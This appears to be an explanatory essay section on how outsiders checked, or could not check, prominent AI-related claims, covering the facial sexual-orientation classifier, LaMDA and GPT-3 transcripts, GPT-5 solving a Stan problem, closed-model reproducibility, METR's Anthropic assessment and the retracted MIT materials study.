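A bigger problem is where the photographs came from. All the straight people's photographs came from one general dating site, but about 90% of the gay men's photographs that Leuner downloaded, and 93% of the gay women's, came from sites for gay users only. Leuner concedes that websites may compress images differently, so the classifier could partly have learned to tell websites apart. Some people may also have appeared in both the training and test sets. About a fifth of the people had more than one photograph, and Leuner describes a random split without mentioning any step to keep one person's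 photographs together. A network built to recognise individuals could then have matched a test photograph to the same person in the training data.

The second replication attributes much of the signal to how people present themselves. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked photographs from a dating site until only a thin border of background remained. A model could still classify sexual orientation better than chance from those pixels, and also from just three numbers giving the brightness of each colour channel. Prenatal hormones cannot explain a signal in the background. Dawei Wang nevertheless agrees with the original researchers about the danger, since people evidently cannot protect themselves by blurring or masking their pictures.

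Simpson had promised to buy someone a drink if the study replicated. The narrow claim that a classifier can separate photographs by sexual orientation probably has replicated, though Simpson was largely right about what the classifier might be detecting.

### The 2024 allegations

In December 2024, Gelman posted a reanalysis by an anonymous psychologist who made a more serious charge, that someone had fudged the data (Gelman, 2024, *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*).

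The psychologist and a collaborator focused on how the study selected users, a step with many researcher degrees of freedom. They took the data that the original researchers had posted online as of March 2022, shuffled them five million times and applied the study's trimming procedure after each shuffle. This left between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, compared with 3,947 in the paper, and between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians, compared with 3,441. The critics wrote that the "only viable conclusion" was that someone had ordered the data by hand. They said that every shuffle of a February 2023 version gave the same counts, which still did not match the paper's. When they shuffled that version once and reran the classifier, every AUC was below 0.57.

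Gelman rejected the phrase "only viable conclusion" because there is always some explanation that nobody has thought of. He had not studied the raw data or run the code, but he agreed that the data set did not seem to have been created quite as the paper described. The low AUCs worried him most because they looked like a large systematic error.

If the critics ran the code correctly, the counts show that the posted files do not reproduce the published table. The counts are weaker evidence of tampering, because the posted files are not the original data. According to a comment in their code, the researchers removed some variables to protect people's anonymity and added a small amount of random noise to others, including age. The trimming step balances the groups by age, so altered ages could change how many people remain after it. But a little noise probably could not account for more than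 300 missing women, and the researchers warned only of "minimally different" results.

The AUCs are harder to interpret. The order of the rows in a file should hardly matter to a classifier, provided that each face stays with its own label. If the critics kept faces and labels together and the AUC still collapsed, the original result must have depended on the row order, which would be damning. But the AUC would also fall from 0.81 to nearly 0.5 if the shuffle had separated the faces from their labels, for example by moving only the labels. According to the comment in the code, the researchers had also "reordered" the face vectors, but it is unclear whether they rearranged the numbers within each face or the faces themselves. If they moved the faces without the labels, the two were already mismatched before the critics began. The passages Gelman quotes do not show which of these happened,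 and they give no AUC for the same files before the shuffle.

The two replications make a true AUC near 0.5 hard to believe, since much cruder information separated similar photographs, but they do not show that 0.81 was right. Anyone with the files could learn a lot by running the classifier on the data as posted and again after reordering the faces, keeping each with its label. On the page where they share the data, Wang and Kosinski invite readers to report problems, but neither appears to have answered the 2024 allegations publicly.

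## Two publicised claims that outsiders could not check: Google's LaMDA and the MIT materials study

People who doubted the Stanford study of faces could download its files and build their own classifiers, but outsiders had nothing to rerun for two other widely publicised claims about AI. One was about a chatbot that Google had not released, and the other about a laboratory whose owner the MIT paper did not name.

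### Good transcripts and bad ones

*Do Large Language Models Understand Us* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) presents conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the public could not use. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, had earlier worked on explanations of the Stanford result based on makeup, glasses and camera angles. He argued that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". In one conversation he told LaMDA a story in which Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and Bob secretly moves them under a sofa cushion. When he asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA chose the drawer, an answer that depends on keeping track of what Alice does not know.

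The economist Gary Smith could not use LaMDA, so he tried GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had opened to the public. He asked it four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. One answer was that it was safe because spiral stairs curve outwards, and another was that it depended on whether he had a TV. Smith concluded that such programs do not know what any of the words mean.

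Gelman could not tell what explained the contrast. Agüera y Arcas might have picked questions that LaMDA handled well, or had the system tuned for them. Smith might have looked for trick questions. Or LaMDA might have been much better. In *Hey, Google engineer! I need your help* (January 2022), Gelman proposed a test to distinguish these explanations. He took eight questions from the essay and four from Smith, and asked for both systems to answer all 12 three times each, with the same settings as before and no special tuning.

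Asking both systems the same questions keeps the choice of questions from favouring one of them. If LaMDA had also done well on Smith's four, trick questions could not have explained the gap. The ban on tuning stops anyone from preparing a system for the list. Repeated runs matter because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so someone can ask a question many times and publish only the best answer. If a chatbot answers a question sensibly 30% of the time, ten tries will produce at least one sensible answer with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Running every question three times and reporting all the answers would expose selection on that scale. It would not measure a success rate precisely, because a chatbot that is right half the time still gets all three right one time in eight.

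The list had two flaws. First, it contained only the opening message of each conversation. The opening message of Alice's story ends by asking whether LaMDA is following, and the question about where she will look comes two messages later, so anyone who ran the test literally would have missed the most impressive answer. Second, the list included "What is your favorite island in the world?", which the essay gives as an example of the prompts used to train LaMDA for conversation. A good answer to that question would be weak evidence, for the same reason that leakage makes a benchmark score weak evidence.

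A Google employee pointed out in the comments that LaMDA was a general language model with extra training on dialogue, so "no tuning" could only mean no tuning for the occasion. LaMDA also generated about twenty candidate replies to each message, then ranked and filtered them before showing one, so even an unedited transcript contained only selected replies. That is fair if every user gets the same treatment, but Gelman's test would then have compared two products rather than the language models alone.

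Smith put the essay's conversations to GPT-3 on its default settings and got poor answers, but there were no results from LaMDA to compare them with. Gelman tried twice to reach Agüera y Arcas, once through a colleague at Google, and heard nothing. In May 2022, Salon's *Why "stealth research" is the bane of scientific inquiry*, a commentary that used Smith's exchanges with GPT-3, reported that there was still no response. It complained that Google barred outsiders from testing LaMDA and did not let employees share results without special permission. The commentary took this reluctance as a sign that LaMDA was weaker than Google wanted people to think, but a company with a secrecy policy would be just as silent about an excellent chatbot. Agüera y Arcas had admitted that LaMDA's replies were sometimes nonsensical but said the ones he published were not atypical, and nobody outside Google could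 find out how often the nonsensical replies occurred.

### Whether people were correcting GPT-3's answers

In March 2022 Smith asked GPT-3 his old questions again and got sensible answers. Some answers to new questions improved overnight. When he asked whether he should use random numbers to grade his students, GPT-3 gave "no definitive answer" on 18 March but answered no on 19 March. Smith had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to label data, and he inferred that they were rewriting the bad answers by hand. Gelman believed him. His post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), originally had a different title, in which he stated that OpenAI had hired "an army of humans" to fix the answers.

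An OpenAI spokesperson told a reporter that the company did not hire people to edit generated answers. Smith said he had been mistaken, and Gelman called his own post misleading and changed its title. The contractors had instead helped produce data that OpenAI used to train the model, and this training could improve its answers to questions that no contractor had seen.

Part of the change was probably due to chance. One of Gelman's readers asked GPT-3 several times whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and got varying answers. Another part was probably due to a new model. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human* noticed that OpenAI had replaced the default version of GPT-3 with one that included the contractor-based training. The commenter asked one of Smith's questions many times and kept getting the same improved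 answer, so chance does not explain everything. Gelman thought the exact cause was still unclear.

A better test would have been to ask GPT-3 new questions of the same kind, which it should still have failed if people had patched only particular questions. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 blog post *My Bet* describes a check like this, using questions that the older GPT-2 had failed. The blogger gave a newer version of GPT-3 the original wording and then a similar new example, and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. Smith did try a few variations, but he took a vague answer to one of them as confirmation of his theory. By then he could have read almost any answer that way, taking a bad one as evidence that GPT-3 understood nothing and a good one as evidence that people had stepped in. Gelman and Loken had criticised psychologists for theories that, like Smith's sceptical one,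 could explain a result in either direction.

### What GPT-3's mistakes say about later models

Gelman's objection to selected transcripts still holds. Nobody can judge how well a chatbot usually does from a handful of good conversations chosen by an employee of the company that built it. Smith's bad conversations record what one version of GPT-3 did in early 2022. They were out of date within three months and are not evidence about later models.

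One of those models impressed Bob Carpenter, a colleague of Gelman's, who wrote about it on the same blog in September 2025. *Show, don't tell* describes a problem with a statistical model that Gelman had written in Stan, a programming language for statistics. Each data point has a true value x that nobody observes, a noisy measurement x*, and an outcome y that depends on x. Stan had to estimate every x as well as five other quantities, which was so inefficient that 100 draws from its sampler carried about as much information as one independent draw.

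Carpenter asked GPT-5 to rewrite the model without the unobserved values. Suppose x has mean μ and standard deviation σₓ, and the measurement error has standard deviation s. Once x* is known, x has variance v and mean m:

v = 1 / (1/σₓ² + 1/s²)

m = v(μ/σₓ² + x*/s²)

If y has mean a + bx and variance σ² when x is known, then given only x* it has mean a + bm and variance σ² + b²v. GPT-5's program based on these formulas worked the first time. Its results matched those of a much longer run of the original model, and two draws now carried about as much information as one independent draw. Carpenter recalled that GPT-3.5 could barely write a valid Stan program for a simple regression. Gelman did not dispute the algebra, but replied that he usually prefers to keep the unobserved values because this makes a model easier to extend.

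Carpenter's example is also a selected success, so it does not show how often GPT-5 gets such problems right. But readers can check the formulas themselves, as with a machine-checked proof, so it would not matter if Carpenter had thrown away 50 failed attempts. A commenter suspected that GPT-5 had memorised something similar. If so, the example would be weaker evidence that GPT-5 can solve unfamiliar problems, but the program would still work.

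Some people went further than Smith and expected AI progress itself to disappoint. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but their forecasts held up well if "six months" was read as six to 18 months. Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Many readers accused that article of falling for company hype, but its numbers for the end of 2026 were too low.

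Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a milder picture. Its median forecast for a difficult mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median was too low by about 13 points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 points on a cybersecurity test. Todd's forecasters were also all predicting the same 18 months, so one burst of progress could have made most of them wrong in the same direction. Even so, neither set of results suggests that a sceptical reader should have bet on slow progress. Gelman's critique gives reasons to distrust a badly supported claim, but such a claim may still be true, or even too modest.

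### Access to closed models today

Anyone can now question the leading chatbots, which removes the obstacle that Gelman met in 2022. But the "same settings" part of his test is still hard to satisfy. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference*, compare closed models, which people can use only through a company's interface, with open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. They describe three problems with closed models:

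- **Versioning.** Companies change a model without always announcing it, as Smith discovered. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% from one version to the next within a few months of 2023. Companies also retire old models, including the original GPT-3, so nobody can now repeat Smith's first experiment.
- **Credit assignment.** A chatbot may include hidden instructions, filters and web search as well as a language model, and outsiders cannot tell which part produced an answer. LaMDA's ranking of twenty replies was an early example.
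- **Information restriction.** A user sees the text of an answer but not the probabilities that the model gave to it and to its alternatives. Researchers need those probabilities for most methods of judging how confident a model is.

Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for showing that something is possible, and for producing solutions that people can verify, which covers Carpenter's example. But a claim about how well a model performs, or whether it beats another, needs a fixed version that others can return to, and Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that guaranteed one. Researchers can at least report the version and the date, which would have helped settle the argument about GPT-3 much sooner.

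Companies also make claims about unreleased models and their own research, which outsiders cannot check with a public chatbot. One answer is to give a few outsiders access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, though its access had some limits. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

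That range shows readers how much depends on researcher degrees of freedom, but they cannot tell which figure to believe because they cannot see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but disagreed about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. This is far better than an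 employee's selected transcripts, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that they cannot examine.

### The materials study

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted a paper called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described a randomised trial in which an unnamed American company gave an AI tool to more than a thousand scientists who were looking for new materials. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

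Two of MIT's leading economists praised the paper in *The Wall Street Journal*. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". *The Atlantic*, *Nature*, NPR and the Freakonomics podcast covered it. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it. Toner-Rodgers said on his website that *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's top journals, had invited him to revise and resubmit it.

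On 16 May 2025, in *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT said that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper or in the truth of the research. It had asked the site that hosted the paper to withdraw it, and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor, who had reported concerns to the university, joined in the statement. MIT referred to "misconduct" but kept the findings of its review confidential, citing student privacy, so the public has not seen the evidence that persuaded it.

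Gelman read the paper after the news broke and found several mistakes in its appendix. Economists mark statistically significant estimates with stars, which a reader can check by dividing each estimate by its standard error. By the usual calculation, the ratio has to be at least 1.96 for significance at the 5% level and 2.58 at the 1% level.

| Estimate | Standard error | Ratio | Level claimed | Approximate p-value |
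|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.195 | 0.105 | 1.86 | 1% | 0.06 |
| 0.024 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 5% | 0.11 |

Neither estimate is significant at the level claimed, and rounding could not explain either discrepancy. The stars on other estimates understated their significance, placing them short of the 1% level although they were more than ten standard errors from zero. The paper also analysed some counts with Poisson and negative binomial regression, two standard methods that usually give similar estimates, with larger standard errors from the negative binomial. In this case the estimates were far apart, and the negative binomial's standard errors were tiny.

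These mistakes did not prove that anything was wrong with the data, since an honest student could have copied numbers from the wrong version of a table. Gelman thought one set of graphs looked more like the work of someone using methods beyond his competence than like fraud. He also admitted that if a journal had sent him the paper, he might have pointed out the inconsistencies, the author might have corrected them, and he would never have known that anything else was wrong. Peer review could thus have removed the clues and left a more convincing paper, as could a program that checks papers for arithmetic errors.

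In January 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, a computer scientist with experience in materials science approached Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the study. He asked how the technology worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have gained so much from it. MIT began its review in early February.

After MIT's announcement, a materials scientist listed more of these problems in BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* Very few American companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and hardly any spread them across fields as different as metal alloys and biomaterials. It was odd for a company to run such a large trial on its own staff and then hand the data to one student. The paper measured the novelty of every material on a single scale based on the positions of its atoms, although new alloys and new polymers differ from earlier ones in quite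 separate ways. The resulting graph looked very much like one from a paper on new drugs that Toner-Rodgers had cited.

The measure of quality had poor construct validity. It compared each material's properties, such as how it bends light, with target values, but companies often care more about whether a material is durable, cheap and easy to make. Yet every analysis produced a clear and significant result. The materials scientist had seen the press coverage months earlier but had not opened the paper, because it seemed unsurprising that AI would make researchers more productive. That may well be true. MIT's statement only means that the study can no longer be used as evidence for it.

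Most of Gelman's statistical tools are for real data that someone has analysed badly, and they are much less useful when the data themselves are in doubt. Gelman argued that a convincing fake is harder to make than it looks, because all the tables have to agree with one another. The surest way to make them agree is to invent the raw data too. Outsiders can check raw data for signs of invention, but in this case they had only the tables.

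Even if a company's data must stay secret, an editor can ask the company whether the experiment took place, but would need to find the contact details independently of the author. BS Detector notes that the glass manufacturer Corning filed a complaint against Toner-Rodgers in January 2025 for registering the web address corningresearch.com. It speculates that he used the address to make the data seem genuine, though nobody has publicly established what it was for.
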